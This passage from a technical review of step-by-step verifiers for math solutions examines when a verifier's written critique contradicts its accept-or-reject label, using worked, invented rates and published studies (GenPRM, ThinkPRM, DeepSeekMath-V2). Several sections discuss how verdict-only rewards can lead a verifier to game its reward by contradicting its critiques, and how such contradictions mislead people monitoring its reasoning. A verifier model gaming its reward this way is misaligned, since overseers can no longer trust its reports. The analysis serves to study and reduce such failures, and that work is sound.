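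At that rate, ThinkPRM's 8,099 training labels would include about 105 contradictions. Human annotators had marked 92.3% of the labeled steps as correct, so about 97 of the 105 would be accepting contradictions on sound steps. About 617 other critiques would correctly report a flaw in a wrong step. The label would therefore be "correct" after 97 of the 714 critiques that state a flaw, an accepting rate of 14%, up from 5% before filtering. In this example, the filter makes contradictions rarer overall but more common after critiques that state a flaw, where they matter most.

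The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If critiques alleged a flaw in only 5% of sound steps instead of 20%, the accepting rate after filtering would be about 3%, lower than before. The assumption that labels contradict right and wrong critiques equally often is also doubtful, since wrong critiques may be worded more hesitantly. If labels contradicted 20% of wrong critiques and 5% of right ones, contradictions would still make up 5% of the steps that pass the filter.

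The effect of such data on a verifier is less certain. A correct label after a wrong critique teaches the model to judge the step directly and give the critique less weight, which would make its labels more accurate but less consistent with its critiques. However, nearly 99% of the labels in the example follow their critiques, so the data as a whole teaches agreement. Any harm would probably appear after critiques that allege a flaw.

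### GenPRM's labels measure progress

Zhao and colleagues had no human labels to filter against, so they estimated them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, wrote 32 to 128 continuations from the end of every step, depending on the difficulty of the problem, and the share that succeeded is the estimated chance of success at that point. The label depends on how much the step changed it:

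progress = chance of success after the step / chance of success before it

A step counts as correct if its progress is at least 0.8. The older rule accepts any step that leaves a chance of success above zero, but Zhao and colleagues noticed that many wrong steps meet that condition, so it accepted too many of them. They also wanted accepted steps to be both correct and useful.

But progress and correctness are different things, as this invented solution shows. The chance of success before step 1 is 0.90.

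| Step | Chance after the step | Progress | Label by progress | Label by the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid, but leads to harder algebra | 0.60 | 0.67 | Wrong | Correct |
| 2. Valid | 0.60 | 1.00 | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Contains a slip that the solver usually notices later | 0.54 | 0.90 | Correct | Correct |
| 4. Contains an error that the solver never repairs | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong |

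The progress rule rejects the valid first step and accepts the faulty third one. A critique that finds nothing wrong with step 1 would be accurate but would still conflict with the label. Zhao and colleagues prompted the critique writer to judge whether each paragraph was correct, not whether it was useful, so the critique and the label apply different standards.

Random variation also causes wrong labels. Suppose a sound step leaves the true chance of success at 0.5, and the estimates before and after it each come from 64 continuations. The measured progress, which is the second estimate divided by the first, will fall below 0.8 about one time in ten. If the true chance is 0.1, this happens about a third of the time.

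Zhao and colleagues filtered out bad labels by checking them against a second source. QwQ-32B, which wrote the critiques, also named the first wrong paragraph of each solution. If its judgment differed from the progress labels on any step, they discarded the whole solution. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. GenPRM's token counts imply about eight steps per MATH solution, so if disagreements were independent across steps, the two sources differed on about 8.5% of steps. The paper doesn't report how often each source was wrong.

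The filter should remove most valid steps that the progress rule rejects, because QwQ-32B will usually find no error in them. The ones that remain are a problem. Apply the earlier invented rates to 100 valid steps whose progress label is "wrong":

- In 76 cases, the critique finds no flaw and the verdict accepts the step. The filter discards these because the verdict disagrees with the progress label.
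- In 19 cases, the critique invents a flaw and the verdict rejects the step, so the filter keeps it.
- In 4 cases, the critique finds no flaw but the verdict rejects the step anyway. The filter keeps these too.
- In the last case, the critique invents a flaw but the verdict accepts the step, and the filter discards it.

The filter keeps 23 of the 100 steps. Of these, 19 have an invented flaw and 4 are rejecting contradictions, so 17% of the kept steps are contradictions, compared with 1.3% when the reference labels are right. More accurate critiques would leave fewer bad examples, but a higher proportion of them would be contradictions. If critiques were right 95% of the time, the filter would keep fewer than 10 of the 100 steps, and half of those would be contradictions.

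The threshold of 0.8 gave the best average F1 on ProcessBench, at 75.2 with one chain. The older rule gave 73.2, and a strict threshold of 1.0, which rejects any step that lowers the estimated chance at all, gave 72.3. But the older rule was better on the OlympiadBench problems, with 73.2 against 72.2 for one chain and 80.6 against 78.4 for eight. These differences are small, presumably in part because the filter had already removed many of the labels on which the rules differ. F1 also ignores the critiques, so a verifier that learned to invent flaws in unhelpful steps would lose no more points than one that learned to reject such steps without giving a reason.

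### One index, many labels

GenPRM's training data may contain contradictions for a simpler reason. The trained verifier writes "Yes" or "No" after each paragraph, but Zhao and colleagues didn't ask for these labels when they generated its training critiques. They prompted QwQ-32B to analyze every paragraph, check it with a program, and return a single index at the end, as ProcessBench does.

The paper doesn't explain how that number became a label for each paragraph. The obvious method is to write "No" after the paragraph with that number and "Yes" after every earlier one. The labels would then come from a conclusion that QwQ-32B reached after reading the whole solution, while each critique contains only what the model had worked out by that point.

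Suppose that QwQ-32B approves paragraph 2, then finds an inconsistency while checking paragraph 4 and traces it to a wrong sign in paragraph 2. It correctly returns 2. GenPRM's training example for paragraph 2 then consists of a critique that approves the paragraph, followed by "No". QwQ-32B's full output is consistent because it explains the reversal, but that explanation is under paragraph 4, so the training example leaves it out.

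The opposite can happen with small objections. QwQ-32B might call a claim in paragraph 3 unjustified, decide at the end that this doesn't matter, and return −1. The critique of paragraph 3 would then end in an objection, but the label would be "Yes".

Agreement filtering can't detect either case, because it compares the index with the progress labels, and both can be right in these cases. The cases may not exist, since Zhao and colleagues may have added a step that rewrote the critiques or removed mismatches. They released their code and data, so a reader could settle this by finding the code that inserts the word "Judgement" and by applying masked reading to a sample of the training critiques. Paragraphs labeled "No" would be the most informative sample, because a critique written before the error was found would stand out there.

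ThinkPRM's data doesn't have this weakness, because QwQ-32B-Preview wrote each label itself immediately after the critique, as the prompt required. Any contradictions in the data therefore come from that model.

### Filtering by step labels or by the final answer

Khalifa and colleagues tested how much the step labels contributed to the filter by comparing it with a version that checked only the last label in each chain. This version kept a chain if the last label was "correct" and the solution's final answer was right, or if the label was "incorrect" and the answer was wrong. It kept 128,000 chains, compared with 65,000 for the filter that checks every label. When the researchers fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used the two verifiers in beam search, the one trained on the larger set did substantially worse.

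The weaker filter lets through chains that reject the wrong step. Suppose an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 6, but the chain reports a nonexistent flaw in step 2, labels that step "incorrect" and stops. The chain passes the weaker filter because the final answer is wrong and the last label is "incorrect", but the stricter filter would discard it. The poor result is therefore evidence that wrong labels harm a verifier, but it doesn't show that those labels contradicted their critiques.

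The weaker filter also removes fewer contradictions. With the invented rates from before, a chain that labels all eight steps has seven unchecked labels, each with a 5% chance of contradicting its critique. About 31% of the surviving chains would contain a contradiction, compared with 10% under the stricter filter. If contradictions in training data lead to contradictions in use, the verifier trained on the 128,000 chains should contradict itself more often. Running masked reading on both verifiers would test this directly.

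Lee and colleagues compared verifiers that label each step, trained on chains filtered by step labels, with verifiers that write one verdict on the whole solution, trained on chains filtered by the final answer. The single-verdict verifiers were slightly better at choosing among solutions to mathematics problems and clearly better on a set of questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. This doesn't contradict Khalifa and colleagues' result, because single-verdict verifiers don't write step labels and so can't learn wrong ones. The weaker filter in Khalifa and colleagues' test left thousands of unchecked step labels in the training text.

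The reference labels also differed in quality. For the 14 subjects, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had labeled the steps, so the filter kept chains in which QwQ-32B agreed with another language model. To test how much bad labels matter, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. A classifier trained on the step labels got much worse, but the generative step verifier was much less affected.

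Label filtering may explain part of that robustness. If the flips happened before filtering, the filter would have removed most chains that disagreed with a flipped label, leaving less data but few bad examples. If they happened after filtering, each flip would have made a chain contradict a label it had agreed with. The result would then mean that a verifier can learn from many contradictory chains and still give accurate verdicts.

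Long solutions rarely pass a filter that requires every label to match. At the 77% rate in the invented example, 27% of five-step chains survive, 12% of eight-step chains and only 0.5% of twenty-step chains. Lee and colleagues found this shift toward shorter solutions in their data from the 14 subjects. They compared solution lengths in the training and test sets using the Wasserstein distance, which is larger when two distributions are further apart. It was 0.2 for the unfiltered data, 0.5 after filtering by final answers and 3.1 after filtering by step labels. The step verifier also tended to help least in the subjects with the largest shift. A verifier trained on few long solutions may be more likely to contradict its own critiques on them, but Lee and colleagues measured only its accuracy.

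### Rewarding only the verdict

Reinforcement learning replaces the filter with a reward. The verifier writes a chain, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring chains more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, a chain with a wrong critique and a right verdict gets the same reward as one in which both are right.

This doesn't necessarily encourage contradictions. If a critique's conclusion is more likely right than wrong, the verifier earns more by following it. The trouble is that when wrong steps are rare, even a fairly accurate critique can be wrong most of the time that it alleges a flaw. Let π be the share of steps that are flawed, *d* the share of flawed steps in which the critique finds the flaw, and *f* the share of sound steps in which it invents one. After a critique that alleges a flaw, the chance that the step really is flawed is:

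π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 7.7% of steps are wrong, as in ThinkPRM's training data, and *d* = 80% and *f* = 20%, then a step has a 25% chance of being wrong when the critique alleges a flaw. A verifier that always wrote "correct" after alleging a flaw would be right three times out of four, so a reward for the verdict alone would push it to contradict its critiques. With *d* still at 80%, following the critique earns more reward only if the verifier invents flaws in fewer than 6.7% of sound steps. The verifier could also earn more by writing better critiques, but changing one word at the end may be easier to learn.

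The same calculation suggests a safeguard. If 29% of the judged items are wrong, following the critique is worthwhile as long as *f* is below about 33%.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to solve problems and criticize its own work as it went. After each reasoning step, the model writes a short justification and a score of 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). It first learned the format from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, which the researchers had filtered by checking the score for the final answer against an answer key. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the critique reward was 1 if the model's score for its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. About 29% of the final answers the researchers evaluated were wrong.

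The reward applied to all the critiques in a solution, although only the last score determined it. In their test data, a solution had about 250 steps. If the model wrote "this multiplication is wrong" at step 40, gave that step a score of 1 and later judged the final answer correctly, training made that contradiction more likely, along with the rest of its critiques. If the last score was wrong, training made all the critiques less likely, including good ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the reward still improves the earlier critiques, because mistakes in them tend to lead to a wrong final score.

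Their results support this for the step scores. The table compares models trained with and without the critique reward. The reference labels come from GPT-5-mini, and the last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps accepted | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| Flawed steps rejected | 31.6% | 57.3% |
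| F1 | 46.4 | 67.4 |
| Share of all steps rejected | 11.1% | 23.1% |
| Rejected steps that were flawed | 57% | 49% |

A reward based on one verdict changed how the model judged hundreds of earlier steps. The model found many more errors and rejected more sound steps. The experiment used one small model and one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The share of rejections that were justified depends heavily on which model provides the reference labels. On problems from the 2024 AIME, GPT-5-mini labeled 19.2% of steps wrong, but Claude Opus 4.7, which Xu and colleagues used as a stronger check, labeled only 10.1% wrong. Of the steps that the trained model rejected, 48% were flawed according to GPT-5-mini's labels. The published accuracies imply that only about 27% of them were flawed according to Claude's labels.

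For each unjustified rejection, the model either invented a flaw, which would be a consistent mistake, or found none and wrote 0 anyway, which would be a rejecting contradiction. The scores in the table would be the same either way. Xu and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, and report no sign of it. Their evidence is that the model didn't give everything the same score, and that in one example its critique caught a mistaken formula. Neither observation tests whether justifications and scores generally agree.

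The examples they print are mostly reassuring on that point, and even in the one they present as a failure, the critique and the score agree. The solver converts an astronomical distance of 3 megaparsecs into 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million. The critique wrongly confirms the conversion, and the score is 1.

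## When critique and verdict disagree, which is right and what does it cost?

No study appears to have checked against human labels whether a step verifier's critique or its verdict is right when the two disagree. The nearest evidence comes from fact-checking, questions about tables and judges of whole answers. A simple calculation suggests that which one is right depends on the direction of the contradiction.

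### Which is more likely to be right

Take the invented rates from the last section: critiques find 80% of real flaws and allege a flaw in 20% of sound steps. Suppose the verdict departs from the critique at random, equally often after right and wrong critiques. The table shows how often the critique would be right when the two disagree:

| Share of steps that are flawed | Accepting contradiction | Rejecting contradiction |
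|---|---|---|
| 7.7%, as in ThinkPRM's training data | 25% | 98% |
| 28.7%, as in the table questions described below | 62% | 91% |

If the verifier rejects a step after finding nothing wrong with it, the rejection is probably a mistake. If it accepts a step after reporting a flaw, the acceptance may well be right, because most reported flaws are false alarms when few steps are wrong.

Real verdicts may not contradict their critiques at random. If the verifier overrules bad critiques more often than good ones, its verdict is right more often than in the table, both when it accepts a step the critique faulted and when it rejects a step the critique approved.

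The clearest real cases come from fact-checking. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists four claims that the model's reasoning concludes are refuted by the evidence, but that its verdict labels "supported". The reference label for all four is "refuted", so the reasoning was right and the verdict was wrong. These cases correspond to accepting contradictions. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, and they may not be typical because they seem to come from a list of claims on which the system failed.

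### GenPRM on questions about tables

In *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025) trained verifiers with GenPRM's method to check step-by-step answers to questions about tables. They hand-labeled 1,916 steps, 550 of them wrong, and compared GenPRM's verdicts with and without its code check. On four datasets, the code check raised step accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter verifier and by 3 to 9 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

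They then examined 60 randomly chosen steps on which the two verdicts differed. The verdict with code was right in 43 cases (72%), though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 81%. Code helped most with counting, adding and looking up particular cells. It did harm when the program printed most of the table, which left the model to find the relevant part itself, and when the model confused row numbers that include the header with row numbers that don't.

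This is only indirect evidence about contradictions because it compares two verdicts, and each may agree with the text before it. The verdict without code presumably reflects the written analysis, while the verdict with code reflects both the analysis and the program's output. The comparison therefore resembles the cosine example, in which GenPRM approved a step, ran a program and then reversed its verdict. It suggests that such reversals are usually right, but it doesn't show which side is right when a label conflicts with the critique's final conclusion.

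The figures give a rough idea of how often the two verdicts differ. In the sample, the verdict with code was right 26 more times than it was wrong, a net gain of 43 right verdicts per 100 disagreements. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points for the smaller verifier and 6.1 for the larger one, so if the sample is typical of both, the verdicts differed on about 21% of steps for the smaller and 14% for the larger. The rate is probably lower in mathematics, where running code added only about one point to GenPRM's F1.

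### What a contradiction costs

The next table contains inferences from the methods described earlier, not measurements. It assumes that selection, search and training use GenPRM's step verdicts, and that revision follows GenPRM in sending the solver only the analysis blocks of rejected steps.

| Contradiction | Cost in selection, search and training | Cost in revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a flawed step (critique right) | The flawed step gets credit | The solver gets no feedback on the flaw |
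| Accepts a sound step (verdict right) | None | None, because the false objection never reaches the solver |
| Rejects a sound step (critique right) | The sound step loses credit | Probably small, because the solver reads that a sound step is sound |
| Rejects a flawed step (verdict right) | None | The solver may read that a flawed step is sound |

If the score is right, a bad critique does no harm in selection or search, but it can still misdirect a revision.

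**Selection and search.** Zhou and colleagues measure selection by the share of right answers among the solutions the verifier accepts. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are right, and a verifier that always follows its critiques accepts 38 of them and 15 of the wrong ones. The share is 38/53, or 72%. If accepting contradictions let through another 5% of the wrong solutions, the verifier accepts 3 more and the share falls to 68%. If rejecting contradictions remove 5% of the right solutions, it loses 2 and the share falls only to 71%. Rejecting contradictions do less harm here because plenty of right solutions remain. In a search that keeps only a few partial solutions, losing a sound one could matter more.

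The harm also depends on which step is mislabeled. Tang and colleagues found only a weak link between a solution's average step score and whether its answer was right. One reason is that answers about tables often include steps that don't affect the result. Giving the final steps more weight improved the accuracy of the selected answers by 1.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the dataset. With that weighting, a wrong label does much more harm on the last calculation than on an irrelevant early lookup.

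**Revision.** In the cosine example, the solver would receive GenPRM's approval of the faulty step without the later correction. This is an inference from the method Zhao and colleagues describe, since they don't print the feedback the solver received for this problem.

Their revision results are good all the same. The table gives average accuracy over two solvers and four mathematics benchmarks:

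| Source of feedback | Before revision | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 45.7% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| GenPRM with 7 billion parameters | 45.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

GenPRM is a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its feedback raised accuracy by 5.8 points, 4.1 of them in the first round. Misleading approvals were therefore too rare or too harmless to cancel the benefit of the other feedback. The gain might have been larger without them, but we can't tell from the averages by how much.

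Other systems don't make feedback depend on an accept-or-reject verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a judge picks one to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight, and a second call turns them into written feedback. One round of revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In this design, a mistaken acceptance can't suppress the feedback, but the feedback could still misstate the chosen improvements.

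**Training.** A contradicting verdict can reward a flawed step or punish a sound one. For example, GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight responses, four sound and four flawed, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. With accurate verdicts, the average reward is 0.5, so each sound response is 0.5 above average and each flawed one is 0.5 below. If the verifier finds the flaw in one response but accepts it anyway, the average rises to 0.625. That response and the four sound ones are then each 0.375 above average, so training reinforces the flawed response as strongly as the sound ones, whose advantage has shrunk. If the verifier accepted all eight, every response would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the group.

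Evidence on whether consistent judges train better models is mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, in seven of eight settings, judges that answered true or false agreed with their own critiques more often than judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10. Yet the ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings create fewer ties between responses, which gives GRPO more training signal and may have outweighed their lower consistency.

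In another test, a small judge assessed all criteria in one call instead of separately. Its consistency fell sharply, and the models trained with it did better in only three of eight comparisons. The single call also made the judge more lenient, so contradictions may not explain the result. Language models gave both the consistency ratings and the final grades. All the tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science.

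Someone who monitors a system by reading its critiques can be misled about its verdicts. A reviewer who reads "17 × 6 is 102, so 112 is wrong" would reasonably assume that the system penalized the step, but if the label was "correct", the system rewarded it.

Showing the label next to the critique would help, but people may give the conflict little weight. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of people reading a model's reasoning about moral questions, participants detected contradictions more reliably than omissions, but their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error. When the verdict was wrong according to the benchmark, they also reported more errors in reasoning that had none. A reviewer who agrees with a verdict might therefore overlook a critique that contradicts it, though the study didn't test verifiers or mathematics.

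### Contradictions as a warning sign

When a step's critique and verdict disagree, a program could send the step to a second check. This is useful only if those verdicts are unusually likely to be wrong and include a good share of all the wrong verdicts.

The last section's example suggests that labels that contradict their critiques are usually wrong, but that looking for contradictions would miss most wrong labels. In that example, 80% of contradictory labels are wrong, compared with 23% of all labels. Contradictions would expose only 4 of every 23 wrong labels, because the other 19 match a wrong critique.

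Annotators' readings of judges' rationales for *PRIMEAPE* suggest an even lower share. Flagging contradictions between rationale and verdict would have caught only 2% of the wrong verdicts, or at most 13% if rationales that implied no clear verdict were flagged too. The judges were comparing pairs of answers, and a step verifier could contradict itself more often. The 2% also doesn't show how likely a contradicted verdict is to be wrong, since that depends on how many right verdicts have contradictory rationales too.

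Disagreement between critique and verdict may be least useful as a warning when strong models wrote the solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They suggest that strong models carry an early mistake through consistently, so the solution looks sound. If a verifier misses the mistake for that reason, it will approve the solution in both its critique and its verdict, and there will be no disagreement to notice.

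A second check is worth the extra computation only if it tends to be right when it overrules the first. *RTLC* (2026) tested this on JudgeBench, where judges compare two answers. The model produced several candidate verdicts, then reviewed their strengths and weaknesses in a final critique. When the final critique disagreed with the majority of the candidates, it was right in 18 of 24 cases (75%), close to the 43 of 60 (72%) for GenPRM's code check. In both studies, though, the disagreement was between two verdicts, and neither selected cases because a critique contradicted its verdict.

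A second model may repeat the verifier's mistake. When one of the five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* was wrong, another of the five was wrong about the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. A program that recalculates the step is less likely to make the same mistake, but it can check only claims that the verifier translates correctly into code.

Rechecking only the contradictory steps takes modest extra computation. GenPRM writes about 345 tokens for each step of a MATH solution. Writing eight new chains for the 5% of steps with a contradiction in the invented example would add about 140 tokens per step on average, compared with about 2,400 for using eight chains instead of one on every step. Some model would also have to read every critique to find the contradictions, and it would flag some consistent ones by mistake. These false alarms matter less here than in a measurement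 because most would lead only to an unnecessary recheck, though a recheck can replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

Disagreement between chains is an alternative warning sign, and the test by Ye and colleagues directly supports its use for a step verifier. It requires several chains per step, but it can flag a step even when every critique agrees with its own verdict.

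## What reduces contradictions?

Developers have tried several changes that should make verdicts follow critiques more closely, but almost all of them measured only verdict accuracy, which can improve without any gain in consistency. Only one experiment below produced a figure relevant to consistency, and it concerned whole proofs, not steps.

### A second pass over the verification

Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, check solutions, and they trained a smaller verifier on the results. In one version of the method, which they call meta-critique, Qwen3-32B works on each solution three times:

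1. It writes an explanation and a label for every step, then a yes or no on the whole solution.
2. A second prompt asks it to criticize that verification. The prompt lists four common faults: accepting a wrong step, rejecting a sound one, giving a right label with a wrong or incomplete explanation, and "Inconsistent final verdict".
3. A third prompt asks it to merge the verification and the criticism into one text that reads as if it came from a single attempt. If the criticism found errors, the merged text has to correct them, update the labels where necessary and end in a verdict that matches the corrected analysis.

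The last two faults on the list matter most here. One is a right label with a wrong explanation, which label filtering doesn't catch. The other is a solution verdict that doesn't match the step analysis. But the merging prompt requires a matching verdict only when the second pass has found an error. Otherwise the model keeps the original labels and verdict, so any mismatch the second pass misses goes into the training data. The same model does all three jobs and may miss its own mistakes.

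The table shows the average ProcessBench F1 of the verifier that explains each label, depending on how its training data came about:

| Source of the training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| One verification per solution | 59.8 |
| One verification, criticized and merged | 62.1 |
| 16 verifications, vote on the solution verdict | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then criticism and merging | 63.7 |
| 16 verifications, vote on each step label | 65.7 |

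The second pass added 2.3 points to a single verification, but it lowered the score when it followed a vote. Voting on step labels helped most, although it used far more computation. The program finds the majority label for each step across the 16 verifications, then randomly picks one verification whose labels all match the majority. Rahman and colleagues labeled 788 steps by hand. The voted labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for labels from a single verification.

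The vote doesn't use the explanations or check the solution verdict of the chosen verification, so that verdict may conflict with the labels before it. The gains are in accuracy. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often the second pass found an inconsistent verdict or how many remained after merging, so the effect on consistency is unknown.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, come closest to testing whether a verdict follows from its reasons. Their verifier reads a whole proof, summarizes the problems it finds and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They first trained it with a reward that ignored the summary:

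reward = format × (1 − |score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the output contains the required phrases and a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier could still earn the full reward by rejecting a flawed proof for an error it doesn't contain, so the reward is also multiplied by a rating from a second model, the meta-verifier, which was trained on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses.

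The meta-verifier checks whether the alleged defects exist and whether the score matches them under the scoring rules. It gives 0 if all the alleged defects are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all the alleged defects are real, or the analysis lists none, it gives 0.5 when the score doesn't match or the wording is inaccurate, and 1 otherwise.

The next table works out the rewards these rules imply, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes and that the format is right:

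| Proof | Verifier's analysis | Score | Reward for the score alone | Reward with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Imaginary fatal flaw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | The real flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | The real flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | No defect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed | Imaginary fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rating removes the incentive, described earlier, to allege a probably imaginary flaw and then accept anyway. That combination now earns nothing, because the score is wrong if the flaw is real and the rating is 0 if the flaw is imaginary.

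Unexplained rejections still earn some reward. Suppose the verifier has found no defect but estimates a probability *p* that the proof has a fatal flaw and 1 − *p* that it is sound. A score of 0 earns 0.5*p* on average and a score of 1 earns 1 − *p*, so the verifier earns more by rejecting without explanation when *p* is above 2/3. With the old reward, the threshold was 1/2.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Shao and colleagues don't report how many scores failed to match the stated defects, but the rating rules limit how many there could be. An analysis with a mismatched score loses at least half a point, so mismatches can affect at most 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% of analyses at an average of 0.85, and at most 8% at 0.96. The real shares are probably much lower, because imaginary defects and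 inaccurate wording also reduce the rating.

The meta-verifier that produced these ratings also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to get high ratings from that particular model. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change would have been stronger evidence.

The method can also miss contradictions when it produces new training labels. In the last two rounds of training, a program replaced the human annotators. It collected several analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier examine only those that scored the proof 0 or 0.5. An analysis that described a fatal flaw but gave a score of 1 would not be examined, and the flaw would not count against the proof.

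### Giving the verdict its own stage

*AgentV-RL* splits verification into stages. The verifier first plans which points to check, without judging any of them. It then checks one point at a time and can run up to three short Python programs. Finally, it writes a review that summarizes why each step was right or wrong, then answers true or false, with any error requiring an answer of false. One agent plans its checks from the problem forward, and another plans from the conclusion backward.

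This should help because the review puts the findings directly before the verdict. Otherwise, the model might have to draw on a check from thousands of tokens earlier. The rule should also help by specifying what the verdict is about. The model that ended its critique of the excircle solution with "yes, but with some reservations" had no such rule. However, a model given the rule still generates its verdict as text, so it can break the rule.

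The published tests measure accuracy. In one test, the verifier chose among 128 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem sample of MATH. The chosen answer was right 72.4% of the time with the untrained base model, 77.4% with the staged verifier without programs, and 79.0% with the staged verifier using programs. Training accounts for part of that gain. Without training, the staged method beat the base model by up to 2.6 points on a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, but it used about three times as many tokens per solution (8,349 against 2,560).

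Training may work against the rule. The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the reference label and −1 if it doesn't, whatever the review contains. The reference labels apparently record only whether the final answer was right, since the training problems come with answers but no step labels. A solution with a faulty step and a right answer would then be labeled "true", and a verifier that found the fault would get −1 for obeying the rule and +1 for answering "true". In ProcessBench, about half of the right-answer solutions to the hardest problems had a flawed step, so such cases could be common if the training problems are hard. The team doesn't report how often reviews and verdicts disagree.

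Combining the two agents can bring back the problem with averaging. When choosing among solutions, the program averages the two agents' probabilities of "true", so it can select a solution in which one agent has reported an error. The rule for revision is stricter, and the verifier writes new suggestions for the solver if either agent rejects the solution.

An older way to separate the verdict from the critique is to replace the written verdict with a number. In Critique-out-Loud reward models, a 2024 design, the model writes a critique, and then an extra output layer called a scoring head uses the finished critique to compute a score. This rules out many parsing errors because no program has to find a verdict in the text. But the scoring head can still give a high score to an answer that the model rejected in its critique, and readers have no written verdict to compare with the critique.

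### Evidence from outside the text

Running a program gives the verifier a result that it didn't write. In the cosine example, the printed "False" eventually led GenPRM to abandon a wrong analysis. Running code improves consistency only indirectly, because if the model corrects its critique before it writes the label, the label can be correct without contradicting the critique.

The measured gains in accuracy are small. In the GenPRM comparison described earlier, writing code added 0.6 points of F1 and running it added another 0.6. For *AgentV-RL*, programs added 0.2 to 1.6 points on MATH problems and 0.5 to 2.6 on college-entrance problems, depending on how many solutions the verifier had to choose from. About one program call in ten ended in an error, which left the verifier with no result to reason from.

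Code also makes another contradiction possible, because the label may now conflict with the analysis or with the program's output. Zhao and colleagues didn't count how often GenPRM leaves such a conflict unresolved.

### Simpler measures

**A strict output format**, with fixed phrases and a boxed verdict, makes parsing easier. Training can enforce it, as the format term in the *DeepSeekMath-V2* reward does. Fine-tuning on well-formed chains nearly eliminated invalid judgments from the smallest ThinkPRM model, but a verifier can still give the wrong verdict in the correct format.

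The examples in a prompt can also show the model how to explain a label. In the example Rahman and colleagues give their verifier, a student miscalculates a compound-interest factor and later rounds the resulting amount correctly. The sample verification marks the rounding step incorrect and includes the explanation that the rounding is right but the input is wrong. Without that explanation, the label would look like a rejecting contradiction.

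The same example shows the limit of this measure, since the label agrees with an explanation that misses an error. The verification attributes the wrong amount entirely to the earlier factor, but the student's division is also wrong, since 60,000 / 1.419067227 is about 42,281, not 42,354.

**Calculating the solution verdict.** If a program derives the solution verdict from the step labels, the two can't conflict. The verifier in *OPV* goes further and returns only an index, as in ProcessBench, and an explanation. It scored 76.8 on ProcessBench, up from 73.6 before training. Both versions gave their verdict as an index, so the gain comes from training rather than the output format.

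When a verdict is calculated from the step labels, mistakes in the labels carry over to it, so a verifier that wrongly rejects only a small share of steps will still reject many long but flawless solutions.

The explanation can also still contradict the index. *OPV* had experts write down the position of each error and the reason for it, but its filter keeps a verification if the position matches and doesn't compare the reasons. The reinforcement learning that follows also gives a positive reward for an index near the right step. A verifier that explains an error in step 3 but returns 4 would therefore earn part of the reward for a verdict that its explanation doesn't support.

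**Ignoring steps whose labels conflict with the solution's reward.** When Rahman and colleagues trained a solver, they tried leaving a step out of the update if its label conflicted with the reward for the whole solution. For example, if the solution scored above average but the verifier had labeled step 3 incorrect, training reinforced every step except step 3. The solver averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step received the same reward. The rule limits the damage from a mismatch but doesn't make the verifier more consistent. It also needed a penalty on the number of steps. Without one, the solver split its work into more and more trivial steps, the verifier marked few of them incorrect, and the rule had almost nothing left to exclude.

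**Masked reading as a filter.** A developer could keep a training chain only if its labels match the reference and a reader who can't see the labels reaches the same verdicts from the critiques. No one appears to have tested this on a step verifier. In the invented example used for label filtering, 1.3% of the surviving steps contained a contradiction. A reader who misreads 3% of critiques would reduce that to about 0.04%. The reader would also wrongly reject 3% of the good steps, so the share of eight-step chains that survive would fall from 12% to about 9%.

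Bad reference labels would limit the benefit of masked reading. Among valid steps that GenPRM's progress rule labels as wrong, masked reading would remove nearly all the rejections that the critique doesn't support. It would keep the more common rejections whose critique contains an invented flaw, because those critiques agree with the label.

### Can enforced agreement make a verifier consistently wrong?

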